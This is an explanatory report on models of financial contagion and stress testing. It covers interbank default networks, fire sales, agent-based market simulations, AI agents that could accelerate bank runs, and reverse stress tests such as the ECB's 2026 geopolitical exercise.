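The rounds of this calculation resemble the selling loop, but they always settle, because firms can only pass losses on, not create new ones. In the circle, A and B had 4 of their own between them, and C received 4. In the chain they had 9, and C received 9. Suppose that B, in the chain, has to sell its assets in a hurry and gets 1 for them instead of 3. C then receives 7 and loses 3. The debts have not changed, so the extra loss of 2 comes entirely from a reaction, B's hurried sale.

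### What studies of real banks found

Upper (2011), in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, reviewed more than 15 studies that applied this kind of calculation to actual banking systems. Most of them let one bank fail, charged the losses to the banks that had lent to it, and checked whether any of those failed in turn. The worst cases varied widely:

| Banking system | Share of its assets in banks that fail through contagion, worst case |
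|---|---|
| Germany, without guarantees | 76% |
| Germany, with guarantees from the state and other banks | 15% |
| Belgium | 20% |
| Italy | 16% |
| United Kingdom | 16% |
| Netherlands, after the failure of a Dutch bank | 7% |

Studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little contagion. One Dutch scenario destroyed about three-quarters of the system, but the "bank" that failed represented all European banks outside the Netherlands combined. Two studies by Elsinger and colleagues, one of them on Austrian banks, used many random shocks instead of choosing a bank to fail. They found that contagious failures were rare compared with failures from ordinary bad loans, but much more likely once a common shock had weakened the banks.

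Defaults alone seldom spread far, because a bank's default can directly cause other banks to lose no more than it owes them. In *How likely is contagion in financial networks?*, Young and Glasserman (2014) derived limits on how much a network can add to losses. Calculating these limits doesn't require a map of the network, only each bank's size, its leverage (assets relative to capital) and the share of its debts that it owes to other financial firms. Suppose a bank has 100 in loans to households and companies and owes 95, including 19 to other banks. Even if all its loans become worthless, the other banks lose 19. If nothing else goes wrong, the banks that fail as a result, directly or through later defaults, can have had at most 19 of capital between them.

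In an earlier draft, Glasserman and Young concluded that expected losses from network effects are small unless banks differ greatly in size and rely heavily on one another for funding. Real banking systems often have a few very large banks, which makes this conclusion less reassuring. In the published version, Glasserman and Young also stress that bankruptcy costs and a loss of confidence can magnify shocks well beyond simple spillovers.

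More links can make a system safer or more dangerous. Suppose a bank fails and causes a total loss of 12 among three other banks with capital of 5 each. If all three lent to it equally, each loses 4 and survives. If only the first lent to it, and borrowed the money from the second, which borrowed from the third, then the first fails and passes on a loss of 7, the second fails and passes on 2, and only the third survives. If the total loss is 18 instead, the three equal lenders lose 6 each and all fail, whereas a single lender that owed the other two nothing would fail alone.

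*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) found this "robust-yet-fragile" tendency in networks of any structure. Contagion may be very unlikely and still spread extremely widely when it occurs, so a system's past resilience to large shocks is a poor guide to how it will handle the next one. Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks, although the German bank Herstatt arguably came close in 1974. This record also calls for caution, because authorities often step in before such losses can spread. In one list of 104 bank failures, almost three-quarters involved a bailout.

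The map of debts is often partly a guess, too. Twenty banks have 380 possible loans among them, but their balance sheets give only 40 totals, one for lending and one for borrowing at each bank. Many researchers filled the gap by assuming that banks spread their lending as evenly as possible. Real banks deal with only some of the others, so their debts are fewer and larger. Upper expects the assumption to make contagion look less likely than it is, and more severe when it happens.

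### Forced sales

Two banks that have never lent to each other can still harm each other if they own the same assets. In *Vulnerable Banks*, Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2015) modelled banks that respond to losses by selling assets until their leverage returns to a target. The sales lower prices, so every other bank that holds those assets also loses money. They applied the model to European banks that held the debt of troubled governments in 2010 and 2011.

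Cont and Schaanning (2017), in *Fire Sales, Indirect Contagion and Systemic Stress Testing*, used a different rule. Their banks do nothing about small losses and sell only when they would otherwise break a limit on leverage. To see how much the rule matters, take a bank with assets of 100 and capital of 5, so that its leverage is 20:

| Fall in asset prices | Capital left | Sales needed to return to leverage of 20 | Sales needed to stay within a limit of 30 |
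|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| 2% | 3 | 38 | 8 |
| 3% | 2 | 57 | 37 |

After a 1 per cent fall, a bank with a target sells almost a fifth of its assets, while a bank with a limit sells nothing. If many banks hold the same assets, the first rule could set off repeated rounds of selling that the second would not. Both rules are plausible, and which one the banks follow can't be determined from their balance sheets.

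Cont and Schaanning found that even with optimistic assumptions about how much selling the markets could absorb, moderately large shocks could set off sales that changed the results of a European bank stress test. They also found that these sales spread losses across banks in a pattern that a price shock alone could not reproduce. A supervisor who tries to make up for missing feedback with a harsher scenario, such as a 25 per cent shock in place of a 5 per cent one, may therefore get the total loss right but assign the losses to the wrong banks.

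In Elsinger and colleagues' Austrian study of a debt network, bankruptcy costs made almost no difference to contagion as long as they stayed below 10 per cent. Above that level, contagion became much more frequent and more severe. The network had a threshold, like the selling loop, and a tester who tried only low costs would have missed it.

### Lenders who do not wait

Upper objects that in all these default studies, banks "sit tight as problems at their counterparties mount". Real lenders usually see trouble coming and cut credit lines, refuse to renew loans or transfer their contracts to someone else. Each of these steps makes the weak bank's failure more likely.

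Such reactions can also change who bears the loss. Suppose A has 12 and owes 10 to B and 10 to D. In the clearing model, each lender receives 6. B, which has other assets of 3, can then pay C only 9 of the 10 it owes. But if B hears rumours and gets its 10 back a week early, it can pay C in full, and D receives only 2. A calculation based on the previous month's debts would have shown losses for B, C and D, when the whole loss fell on D.

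Lenders also have to act on the losses they expect, which may be far from the losses they eventually suffer. When Herstatt failed in 1974, people expected its creditors to lose much more than they did. By 1999, the creditors had recovered 72 per cent. A calculation that uses the final figure would understate how frightened lenders were at the time of the failure.

Müller's study of Switzerland, which Upper describes, shows how much the withdrawal of funding can change the results. She assumed that all banks called in their loans to one another at once. Every bank was solvent at the start, but about 20 per cent of them, with just over half of the system's assets, lacked the cash to repay. Their defaults left other banks short, until banks with almost 90 per cent of the assets had run out of cash. Only banks with under 5 per cent of the assets became insolvent. An earlier study of defaults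 in Switzerland had found little danger of contagion. Müller's scenario is extreme, since some banks would normally renew their loans, and she found less contagion when banks could draw on credit lines. Still, changing one assumption about behaviour mattered far more than most refinements to the network of debts.

The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 is the best real test of these models. The cost of insuring Lehman's debt had been rising for months, and the firm had found it increasingly hard to borrow. After it failed, no major institution failed because of direct losses on its claims on Lehman, although government support may explain part of this. The damage came from a run on money market funds and from uncertainty about who would fail next, which stopped banks from dealing with one another. None of the models Upper reviewed included a run on money market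 funds, and he concludes that a good network model would probably not have predicted the shock waves. Economists had already described the mechanism in theory, but the simulations left it out.

### The case for simple models

A model without reactions needs fewer guesses. Modellers who add behaviour they have not observed can get very different results depending on the rule they choose. From the same 1 per cent fall, one of the two selling rules produces sales of 19 and the other produces none. Debts, by contrast, are written in contracts, and supervisors in several countries require banks to report them.

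Defenders also argue that a model can be useful without getting the size of contagion right. A supervisor deciding which banks need closer attention mainly needs the model to identify the same banks under different assumptions. In Upper's own work on German data, some banks appeared dangerous however he specified the model. A Mexican study found that some small banks could bring down other banks, though not large ones, a possibility people had apparently not considered before. Upper adds that good data on the big investment banks' debts, together with a working model, might have reduced the uncertainty in 2008. This might have helped to calm the panic, even though the model leaves panic out.

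This is a good defence of using network models to find exposures, but a weaker one of using them to stress test a system, which Upper thinks they are not ready for. A model that leaves out reactions in effect assumes that no firm responds. That assumption is reasonable for a sudden failure that is over in hours, but less so as more firms have time to respond. Participants that react within seconds could narrow the range of events for which it holds.

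Banks also change their links in response to danger. *Too Interconnected to Fail* (Hüser, 2015) surveys theories of how banks form connections when they know that contagion is possible. Such theories could help a supervisor judge whether a new rule would change the network, but they need assumptions about what banks want and know that the simple models don't need.

### Deposits that AI agents can move

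Network models of debt leave out a reaction that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve described in Milan on 16 November 2026, in a speech on *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), he said that even legitimate AI agents acting for bank customers could speed up runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards. EconoTimes reports that an agent might move a customer's money automatically when it detects a better interest rate elsewhere or a sign of strain at the bank.

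A clearing model treats a deposit only as a sum that the bank owes. Suppose a bank owes depositors 100 and has 20 in cash and loans worth 85 if it keeps them. It can pay everyone and have 5 left over, so it passes. But if depositors withdraw 60 today and a quick sale brings in only 80 per cent of a loan's value, the bank must sell loans worth 50 to raise the missing 40. It then has loans worth 35 and still owes 40, so it is insolvent, even though no borrower has defaulted.

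The turning point in this example is a withdrawal of 40. If depositors expect withdrawals to stay below that, they can safely stay. If they expect more, uninsured depositors have a reason to leave first, and by leaving they make the expectation come true. Eisenberg and Noe's model has only one consistent outcome, but here the same balance sheet has two, and better data on debts can't show which will happen.

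The speed of withdrawals also matters. Suppose the bank can borrow 4 an hour against its loans without selling them. If withdrawals of 60 take twelve hours, it can borrow 48, more than the 40 it lacks. If they take ten minutes, it can borrow less than 1. The clearing model gives the same result in both cases because its rounds are only steps in a calculation and don't represent time. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper article on the speech, reports that Barr spoke of runs within minutes that could outpace banks' cash management and their supervisors.

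Barr describes a kind of failure and one of its conditions, speed, but doesn't estimate how large it would be or when it would happen. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make it unlikely that any agent, including Meta's personal agent Muse, will sweep up all consumers' deposits soon. But the hurdles may not last, and inertia protects a bank less once customers have told an agent to look for better rates.

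Sanneh (2026), in *Bank runs historically not a 'death sentence' for banks*, reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied more than 3,000 past bank runs and found that weak finances predicted better than pure panic whether a run would lead to a failure. Testing a bank's assets and debts can therefore reveal much about which banks a run would destroy, even if it can't predict the run. But those runs took place before AI agents could move deposits in minutes, and a sound bank needs time to show that it is sound and to borrow against its loans.

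Barr also called for safeguards, including proof that the customer consented to the specific action and technical limits on what an agent can do. A cap on how much agents can transfer in an hour would give the bank in the example time to borrow, and a supervisor would not need to know beforehand what would start the run. Choosing a sensible cap would still require an estimate of how many customers' agents would move money at the same time, which a map of debts does not contain.

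## Agent-based models of markets as stress tests

The number of customers' agents that would move money at once depends partly on how each agent responds to the others. Economists can study this with an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many separate decision-makers. The modeller gives each decision-maker some money and a rule for reacting, then runs the simulation and observes the whole market.

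### One round of a simulated market

In each round, every simulated trader applies its rule to the current price, and perhaps to some earlier ones, then submits an order to buy or sell, or does nothing. The market matches buyers with sellers, which produces a new price, and the next round begins.

Some models copy how a real exchange matches orders. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which traders have offered to buy or sell. *Effects of Limit Order Book Information Level on Market Stability Metrics* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the best offer to buy is $12.50 and the best offer to sell is $12.51. A large sell order uses up all the offers to buy at $12.50 and $12.49. The best remaining offer to buy is $12.48, so the gap between the best offers has grown from one cent to three. Traders respond with new orders, and the price settles at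 $12.49. If they had withdrawn their orders instead, the next large sale would have pushed the price down further.

Simpler models have no order book. They raise the price when traders want to buy more than they want to sell, and lower it when traders want to sell more than they want to buy.

### When a shock fades and when it grows

Many models contain two types of trader. Fundamentalists believe that an asset has a certain value, so they buy when the price is below it and sell when the price is above it. Trend followers buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling. Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, a review of the field, give a well-known equation for how the two types move the price together. Without its random element, and slightly simplified, it is:

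price change = α × [F × (value − price) + T × (last price change)]

F is the number of fundamentalists, T is the number of trend followers, and α measures how strongly one trader's orders move the price. Suppose α is 0.01, the value is 100 and there are 150 traders. A rumour then knocks the price from 100 to 95:

| Round | Price with 100 fundamentalists and 50 trend followers | Price with 30 fundamentalists and 120 trend followers |
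|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 90.5 |
| 3 | 101.3 | 88.0 |
| 5 | 100.3 | 92.6 |
| 7 | 99.5 | 108.4 |
| 9 | 100.3 | 120.8 |

With 50 trend followers, the shock has almost disappeared by the fifth round, but with 120, the price swings further from 100 each round. The threshold is 100 trend followers, where α × T equals 1. The selling loop has a similar threshold for Nf.

The mix can also change during a run. In a model by Brock and Hommes that Choi and Choi describe, traders move to whichever strategy has recently made more money:

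share of trend followers = e^(β × profit of trend followers) / (e^(β × profit of trend followers) + e^(β × profit of fundamentalists))

Traders switch strategies more eagerly when β is higher. If trend following has recently earned one unit more, 93 of the 150 traders follow trends at a β of 0.5, and the market stays stable. At a β of 1, 110 of them do, and the next small shock will grow. The market can therefore become unstable after a period of profitable trend following, even if the tester does not change the mix of traders. Hall's story of traders adopting whatever model makes money has the same structure.

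### Corporate bond funds

Braun-Munzinger, Liu and Turrell (2016), economists at the Bank of England, applied these ideas in *An agent-based model of dynamics in corporate bond trading*, which simulates 1,000 funds that invest in American corporate bonds. Forty per cent of the funds buy when the price is below their estimate of the bonds' value and sell when it is above, 40 per cent follow trends, and 20 per cent are index funds, which trade only when investors add or withdraw money. A single dealer sets the price, and investors move money between the funds according to past returns.

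Some of the model's numbers came from market data. For example, a fund that does 1 per cent worse than average loses 1.13 per cent of its money to withdrawals, while one that does 1 per cent better gains only 0.62 per cent. The economists fitted five other numbers, such as how sharply the dealer changes the price, so that simulated returns resembled real ones in six statistical respects. With the best settings, 38.9 per cent of runs matched all six. But they knew of no data on how many funds follow trends, so they assumed the 40 per cent.

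The economists then raised the yearly losses that funds expect from defaults from 0.04 to 0.35 per cent, about as large a change as that between 2007 and 2008. Bond yields, which rise when prices fall, climbed past their new long-run level before coming back. When the economists switched off trend following, yields no longer overshot. Tripling how strongly investors reacted to poor returns raised the peak by only about 10 per cent. The model's main result therefore depends heavily on trend following, and the real extent of such trading is unknown.

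An agent-based model used as a stress test works like the whole-market simulations that Cliff and Northrop proposed. A tester varies the shock, the mix of traders or the market's rules over many runs, and reports the spread of results and any point at which they change abruptly. Braun-Munzinger and colleagues varied the share of index funds in this way, running each version 250 times. A larger share had different effects under two shocks, so a single scenario would have shown only one of them. After bad news about defaults, it reduced the overshoot, because index funds do not trade on news. After a sudden withdrawal of 5 per cent of the funds' wealth, it made big jumps in yields more likely, because fewer funds were looking for bargains.

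They also tested a rule that makes funds pay departing investors over 20 days instead of at once. The rule made little difference in the basic version of the model, but it cut the peak in yields by more than 10 per cent when the shock was large and investors were three times as sensitive as normal. Even if the exact percentages are wrong, a regulator could use these results to judge when the rule would be worth the delay to investors.

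### Borrowed money

Many traders borrow, which the bond funds can't do. *An Agent-based Model for Financial Vulnerability* (Bookstaber, Paddrik and Tivnan, 2014), a working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, models how money flows from lenders, through large dealer banks, to the hedge funds and others that trade with it. Collateral, the assets that secure the loans, moves the other way.

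Bookstaber and colleagues' model covers forced sales that begin with either a fall in asset prices or a loss of funding. Suppose a hedge fund has assets of 100, of which 90 is borrowed, and its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least 10 per cent of its assets. If prices fall by 4 per cent, the fund has assets of 96 and only 6 of its own money, which supports assets of 60, so it must sell 36. If prices don't move but the lender becomes nervous and raises the minimum to 12.5 per cent, the fund can keep only 80 and must sell 20. If both happen, it must sell 48. A scenario that specifies only asset prices leaves out the change in the lender's minimum. The researchers concluded that reactions to the first losses matter more for the extent of a crisis than the losses themselves.

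### Four channels at once

*Foundations of system-wide financial stress testing with heterogeneous institutions* (Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues, 2020) presents the largest of these models for European banks. The model starts with each bank's losses from the European Banking Authority's 2018 stress test and simulates how the banks react. A bank that has used up half of its capital buffer tries to rebuild it by withdrawing loans and selling assets. Trouble can spread in four ways: banks lose money on loans to failed banks, sales lower the prices of assets that others own, lenders withdraw funding, and falling prices oblige borrowers to provide more collateral.

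The economists switched these channels on and off. They assumed that selling 5 per cent of an asset lowers its price by 5 per cent, and averaged the share of banks that failed across the runs in which at least 5 per cent failed. Losses on loans alone caused about 20 per cent of banks to fail, and each of the other three channels alone caused no failures. With all four switched on, about 80 per cent failed. Farmer and colleagues say the combined effect can be as much as 5.5 times the sum of the separate effects, although these rounded figures give a ratio of 4. A supervisor who studied the channels one at a time would have judged three of them harmless.

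They also found that stable and unstable systems can produce the same official result. When they halved the official losses, no bank failed before the banks reacted. Once the banks reacted, about 90 per cent failed if failing banks sold everything in a hurry, but only about 10 per cent failed if the authorities could close banks without harming others. Even with a quarter of the official losses, about 50 per cent of banks failed when sales were hurried, compared with about 10 per cent under the full losses without reactions. This is further evidence that a harsher scenario can't make up for leaving out feedback.

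These percentages are probably too high. No firm in the model can buy, even when prices become attractive, and a bank that loses funding can't find a new lender. The official scenario was also severe partly because its designers had past crises in mind. Those crises included reactions like the ones in the model, so the model may count some of them twice. The economists did not know which banks had lent to which, so they drew a new random network for each of the 100 runs behind every result. They claim only that the general patterns hold, and they checked these under a range of assumptions.

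### What central banks do with them

Central banks have started to use models of this type. *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7 group of large economies by staff of the Banque de France and Bank of England, describes a new set of agent-based models. These apply a shock to individual firms' balance sheets, use rules based on observed behaviour to work out how much each firm would buy or sell, and can then calculate the new price and a second round of reactions. The European Central Bank has a model of banks, investment funds and insurers that the central banks of Germany, Italy and France have developed further. The Bank of England's models estimate orders for British government and corporate bonds from individual firms in six sectors.

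The report also warns that models often average out differences between firms, which weakens the feedback. Suppose, for example, that 100 funds own an asset, and each sells its whole holding once the price has fallen by a set limit. The limits are 0.1 per cent, 0.2 per cent and so on up to 10 per cent, and each fund's sale lowers the price by another 0.1 per cent of its starting level. A fall of 0.1 per cent makes the first fund sell, which takes the fall to 0.2 per cent and makes the second fund sell, until all 100 have sold and the price is down 10.1 per cent. If the modeller gives every fund the average limit of 5.05 per cent, no fund sells after the same 0.1 per cent fall.

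Variety makes the market more fragile here, whereas it made the market safer in the earlier example of the selling loop, where some agents bought as others sold. The result is also very sensitive to small details. If the second fund's limit were 0.3 per cent instead of 0.2, the selling would stop after one fund.

Price impact is another weak point. The Banque de France and Bank of England note that modellers usually estimate it from ordinary trading. The estimate may not hold for much larger forced sales, and it leaves the buyers unspecified. Assuming that an outsider always buys is reasonable in a model of one sector, but less so in a model meant to cover the whole system.

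### Rebuilding the crash of 2010

*An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) simulates the futures market where the Flash Crash began. Its traders have no strategy and cannot learn. Each class of trader, such as fundamental traders, market makers and high-frequency traders, places orders at its own typical speed and distance from the current price. The simulated market's price changes and volatility resembled those of the real one, and experiments with the model supported the leading explanation of the crash, that a large automated sale started it and other traders' reactions made it worse.

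Their 2014 paper gives the prices at which the main events occur. Automated traders begin to retreat when the price is 24 ticks below its recent average (a tick is the smallest possible price change). Fundamental traders withdraw when the price is 70 ticks below where it started the day, and automatic sell orders add to the fall. Trading pauses when the price falls faster than a certain rate.

Under these rules, a large sale is likely to cause a crash, but some of the rules may be partly wrong. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders responded to prices much as usual, which suggests that a sudden retreat describes the slower market makers better. Veryzhenko and Oriol point out in *Post Flash Crash Recovery* that other modellers have explained such crashes differently.

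Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues objected in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (2022) that the earlier model reproduced only the rough shape of the crash. They built a more detailed model, in which each round lasts a tenth of a second, and added a seller that copied the mutual fund's program. Once their simulated crash resembled the real one, they ran it repeatedly under different conditions.

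The crash was smaller when fundamental traders acted more often, as one might expect. But its size did not change steadily with the share of trading volume that the program sold, or with the number of contracts that market makers were willing to hold. If this pattern holds, a tester who tried only a low and a high setting could miss the worst one in between, and a regulator could not assume that raising market makers' limits would always help. This finding is more useful than the reproduction itself, because nobody could have learned it from the records of one crash.

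*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) extends the idea beyond a single market by joining an order-book model, based on the one by Paddrik and colleagues, to a network of investors who use borrowed money and own some of the same assets. According to Choi and Choi, a flash crash in one asset can then force investors to sell other assets to meet demands for collateral.

### Can these models produce a failure that nobody wrote?

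Supporters say that agent-based models can reveal failures that nobody put into a scenario. This is true in the sense that the modeller does not have to specify the path of prices. In the example with 150 traders, the equation does not specify a fall to 88 or a rise to 121. Braun-Munzinger and colleagues found that yields in some of their runs stayed high for a long time without any applied shock. The collapse of 80 per cent of the simulated banks is a stronger case, since three of the four channels had seemed harmless.

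The modeller chooses the rules that make a failure possible, so a claim that the model anticipated the failure is only as strong as the case for choosing those rules beforehand. Simulations of the 2010 flash crash are therefore weak evidence of foresight, because their designers already knew which seller to add. In *The deeds of speed*, Kårvik, Noss and colleagues (2018) asked a more open question about the role of high-frequency traders in flash crashes. Choi and Choi report that crashes in their model became more frequent as the share of these traders rose. A regulator could monitor that share without knowing what the next crash will look like.

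A surprising result can also come from a flaw in the model's rules. In one version of the European model, a shock 80 per cent as large as the official one caused fewer failures than a shock 60 per cent as large. Farmer and colleagues traced this to banks that failed immediately and so never sold anything, while weakened survivors did. Real banks would have had time to sell before failing, so the result mainly reflects the model's timing rather than how banks behave. Modellers therefore need to trace an unexpected failure back through the steps that caused it before treating it as a warning.

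Failures that a simulation's rules exclude are harder to notice. A simulated trader that can only buy, sell or wait will never set up a message board, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, no matter how many times the modeller runs the simulation. Traders controlled by large language models can take a wider range of actions, but Choi and Choi consider the evidence from such simulations preliminary.

Modellers have also done little to test their models on data they had not already used. Of six prominent studies or families of models that Choi and Choi compare, only one has undergone such a test, and it forecasts national economies rather than market crashes. Choi and Choi think agent-based models are better suited to exploring scenarios and mechanisms than to short-term forecasts. Supervisors may be able to use a model most reliably by comparing versions of it, such as one with hurried sales and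 one without, because some of the errors in its assumptions will affect both.

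## Reverse stress tests that start from the failure

A reverse stress test begins with the damage, whereas the tests and models described so far begin with a shock and work forward. The tester decides what counts as failure, finds the scenarios that would cause it, ranks them by how plausible they are, and then decides how to respond.

The result of a reverse stress test can depend heavily on how failure is defined. If Silicon Valley Bank lost 35 per cent of its equity value for every two-point rise in interest rates, as its own estimate implied, that value would reach zero after a rise of almost six points. If failure means that depositors lose confidence, a smaller rise is enough. Under either definition, the bank fails because rates rise, which most American scenarios at the time did not feature. After the bank's collapse, *Finding the Blind Spots Before It's Too Late* (Schaanning, Hardy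 and colleagues, 2023) introduced tools for running interest-rate tests in reverse.

### Finding the nearest failure

*Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, 2013) defines the problem as finding the most likely scenario among all those with a loss at or above some threshold.

Suppose a firm's loss is 2x + y, where x and y are independent, normally distributed factors measured in standard deviations from their average values. The firm fails if it loses 5 or more. Scenarios become less likely with distance from the average values, so the most likely failure is the nearest point on the line 2x + y = 5. The shortest route to that line meets it at a right angle, which makes x twice as large as y. The nearest failure is therefore x = 2, y = 1, at a distance of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24 standard deviations.

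Now suppose the two factors do extra harm when they occur together, so that the loss is 2x + y + xy. The nearest failure moves much closer. Correlation between the factors also brings it closer, even if the loss formula stays the same:

| Loss | Nearest failure | Distance | Chance of losing 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + y | x = 2.00, y = 1.00 | 2.24 | 1.3% |
| 2x + y, with a correlation of 0.5 | x = 1.79, y = 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.9% |
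| 2x + y + xy | x = 1.32, y = 1.02 | 1.67 | 3.9% |

A tester whose model leaves out xy would calculate a loss of 3.66 for the scenario in the last row and conclude that the firm survives. Working backwards does not reveal an interaction that the model lacks.

The selling loop can be reversed too. A first shock of s produced a total fall of s/(1 − Nf), so a total fall of 25 per cent requires a first shock of 25 × (1 − Nf) per cent. With no feedback, the first shock must be 25 per cent. If Nf is 0.8, as with 400 agents, a shock of 5 per cent is enough, and if Nf is 0.96, a shock of 1 per cent is enough.

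Suppose that first shocks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and that each of the 400 firms would fail if the price dropped by 25 per cent. A firm that ignores the others' sales would conclude that it fails only after a shock of at least five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. Once those sales are counted, a shock of one standard deviation is enough, and the probability of one at least that large is about 1 in 6. All 400 firms could carry out a reverse test competently and make the same mistake.

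A supervisor who includes the loop can decide how large a shock the market should survive and work out the limit Nf must stay below. But to rank the failures by plausibility, the supervisor must know how likely each value of Nf is, and nobody has records of markets full of AI agents to estimate this from.

### Plausible worst cases

In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) set a limit on how implausible a scenario may be and searched for the largest expected loss within that limit. They measured implausibility as distance in standard deviations, adjusted for how the factors usually move together.

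They applied this to a portfolio of 100 loans worth €1 million in total, with an expected profit of about €16,000. In one version, borrowers with a weak credit rating had loans in Swiss francs. A hand-picked scenario in which GDP shrinks by 3 per cent was 5.42 standard deviations from normal, yet it left the expected profit at €15,950. Another scenario, equally far from normal, produced an expected loss of €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that the rules required.

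The search also found that the dangerous direction depended on how far it went:

| Furthest distance allowed | Worst move in the franc | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Weakens by 2.00 standard deviations | €15,400 |
| 4 | Strengthens by 3.78 | −€26,084 |
| 6 | Strengthens by 5.74 | −€136,000 |

A slightly stronger franc helps the bank because it raises the euro value of the margin borrowers pay. A much stronger franc makes their debts so large that many default. A tester who tried only moderate scenarios would have concluded that the bank should worry about a weak franc.

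Breuer and colleagues also proposed a check for interaction, which compares the sum of the losses the bank would suffer from each factor alone with the loss in the full scenario. The two match in every scenario only if the factors do not interact. In the middle row of the table, the separate losses added up to 65.8 per cent of the total, so about a third of the damage came from the factors moving together. In the example with xy, that share is 27 per cent. A tester can use the check to see whether studying factors one at a time would be misleading, but it can detect only interactions that the model already contains.

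Glasserman and colleagues wanted to rely less on an assumed distribution. They average the market moves from past occasions when the portfolio lost at least the threshold amount. This average is usually more extreme than the most likely failure, because some losses far exceed the threshold. In the example with a loss of 2x + y, the average failure is x = 2.31, y = 1.16 rather than x = 2, y = 1. They therefore scale the average down. For market data, in which extreme moves are more common than under a normal distribution, they typically multiply it by 0.80 to 0.86.

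Their method needs a record of losses at least as large as the threshold. *Extreme value techniques for stress scenario selection under elliptical symmetry and beyond* (Zhou and Nolde, 2025) extends it to handle sparse data on extreme losses, but no technique can average failures that have never happened. Glasserman and colleagues note that simulated data would also work. A tester could run an agent-based model many thousands of times, keep the runs that end in a crash and look for what they have in common.

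### Reversing the failure of a whole system

In *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, Grigat and Caccioli (2017) started from a failure in which each of 44 European banks loses at least a given share of its capital, such as a tenth, and looked for the smallest shocks that would cause it. In their model, a bank marks down a loan as soon as the borrower loses capital, even without a default. A number λ measures how much the network magnifies losses from one round to the next, much like Nf in the selling loop.

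The smallest harmful shock shrank and became concentrated in fewer banks as λ rose. When λ was well above 1, the size of the shock hardly depended on the size of the final loss. A supervisor could then identify the banks where the trouble would start, but could not tell from the shock whether the crisis would be mild or severe.

Grigat and Caccioli then tested a remedy by raising the system's total capital by 5 per cent and giving most of the increase to the banks where the shock was concentrated. When λ was above 1, this reduced losses more than giving every bank 5 per cent extra. The ranking of banks was also fairly stable. When they changed each bank's capital at random by up to 10 per cent, banks moved by an average of 0.8 places in the ranking. However, they had to estimate who had lent to whom from each bank's totals, and they assumed that banks do not react to their losses.

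In *Reverse stress testing*, Baes and Schaanning (2023) model banks that respond to a shock by selling assets in the way that costs them least. An algorithm then looks for the shocks that cause the most contagion even when banks respond this way. Using data from the 2016 European stress test, they generated 10,000 worst-case scenarios and sorted them into twelve families, each concentrated in a particular region. The scenarios varied widely but tended to hit the same banks. Baes and Schaanning concluded that the exact scenario matters less than putting enough stress on the most vulnerable banks.

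If this holds more generally, it is a strong argument for the method, because a supervisor could find the weak points of a system without knowing what will set off a crisis. But every scenario came from a single model with one channel of contagion. In *Reverse Stress Testing*, his comments on an earlier draft, Düllmann (2019) noted that the banks with the largest initial losses were not those that lost most from forced sales. He also questioned how plausible the worst cases were. The researchers had made sure that asset prices moved together as they had in the past, but this does not show how likely any one scenario is.

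In *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024) estimate those probabilities using a model of the euro area's economies and about 90 of its banks, in which weaker lending harms the economy and a weaker economy harms the banks. They simulate many possible futures, keep those in which the banks' capital falls below a chosen level, and can then pick those closest to a story policymakers care about. They draw the shocks from distributions estimated on past data, so the probabilities are reliable only if future shocks resemble past ones.

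### The European test of 2026

Supervisors have mostly required reverse tests of individual firms. Grigat and Caccioli wrote in 2017 that the United Kingdom and the European Union required them. The Financial Services Authority, Britain's regulator until 2013, asked firms to identify the circumstances that would make their business unviable. *Reverse stress testing of the banking sector*, by Plašil and Časta, presents the Czech National Bank's method for testing a whole banking sector, which the bank uses alongside standard tests.

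In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) had 110 banks run a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk, such as the risk from wars and sanctions. The ECB announced the test on 12 December 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *ECB to conduct reverse geopolitical risk stress test*, 2025) and published the results on 31 July 2026 (ECB, 2026). The test replaced one that the banks already had to do for their supervisor as part of their yearly capital planning.

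The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes a test in which each bank had to find a scenario that would lower its main capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger fall. The banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide new support. They also had to report the effects on their cash position and list the steps they would take in response.

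The banks' scenarios included military conflict, broken supply chains, sanctions and cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, had already criticised the test in June for failing to anticipate the closure, and reported that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. The ECB points out in its report that it had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to its own business, rather than the most likely one. That is a fair answer to the charge of poor forecasting, but it also means that the exercise left out the ranking by plausibility that the mathematical version depends on.

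Some of the results look too optimistic. The ECB found that several banks projected no meaningful strain on their cash despite the large loss of capital. In the banks' own scenarios, the median liquidity coverage ratio fell only from 186 to 163 per cent over a year. This ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the withdrawals it would face in a month of stress, and the minimum is 100 per cent. Some banks also needed far more extreme shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB notes that such a bank may be safe, or its model may underestimate the effects of shocks.

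The most useful evidence about interaction came from the banks' planned responses:

| Planned response | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Suspend or cut dividends | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Tighten lending standards | 47% |
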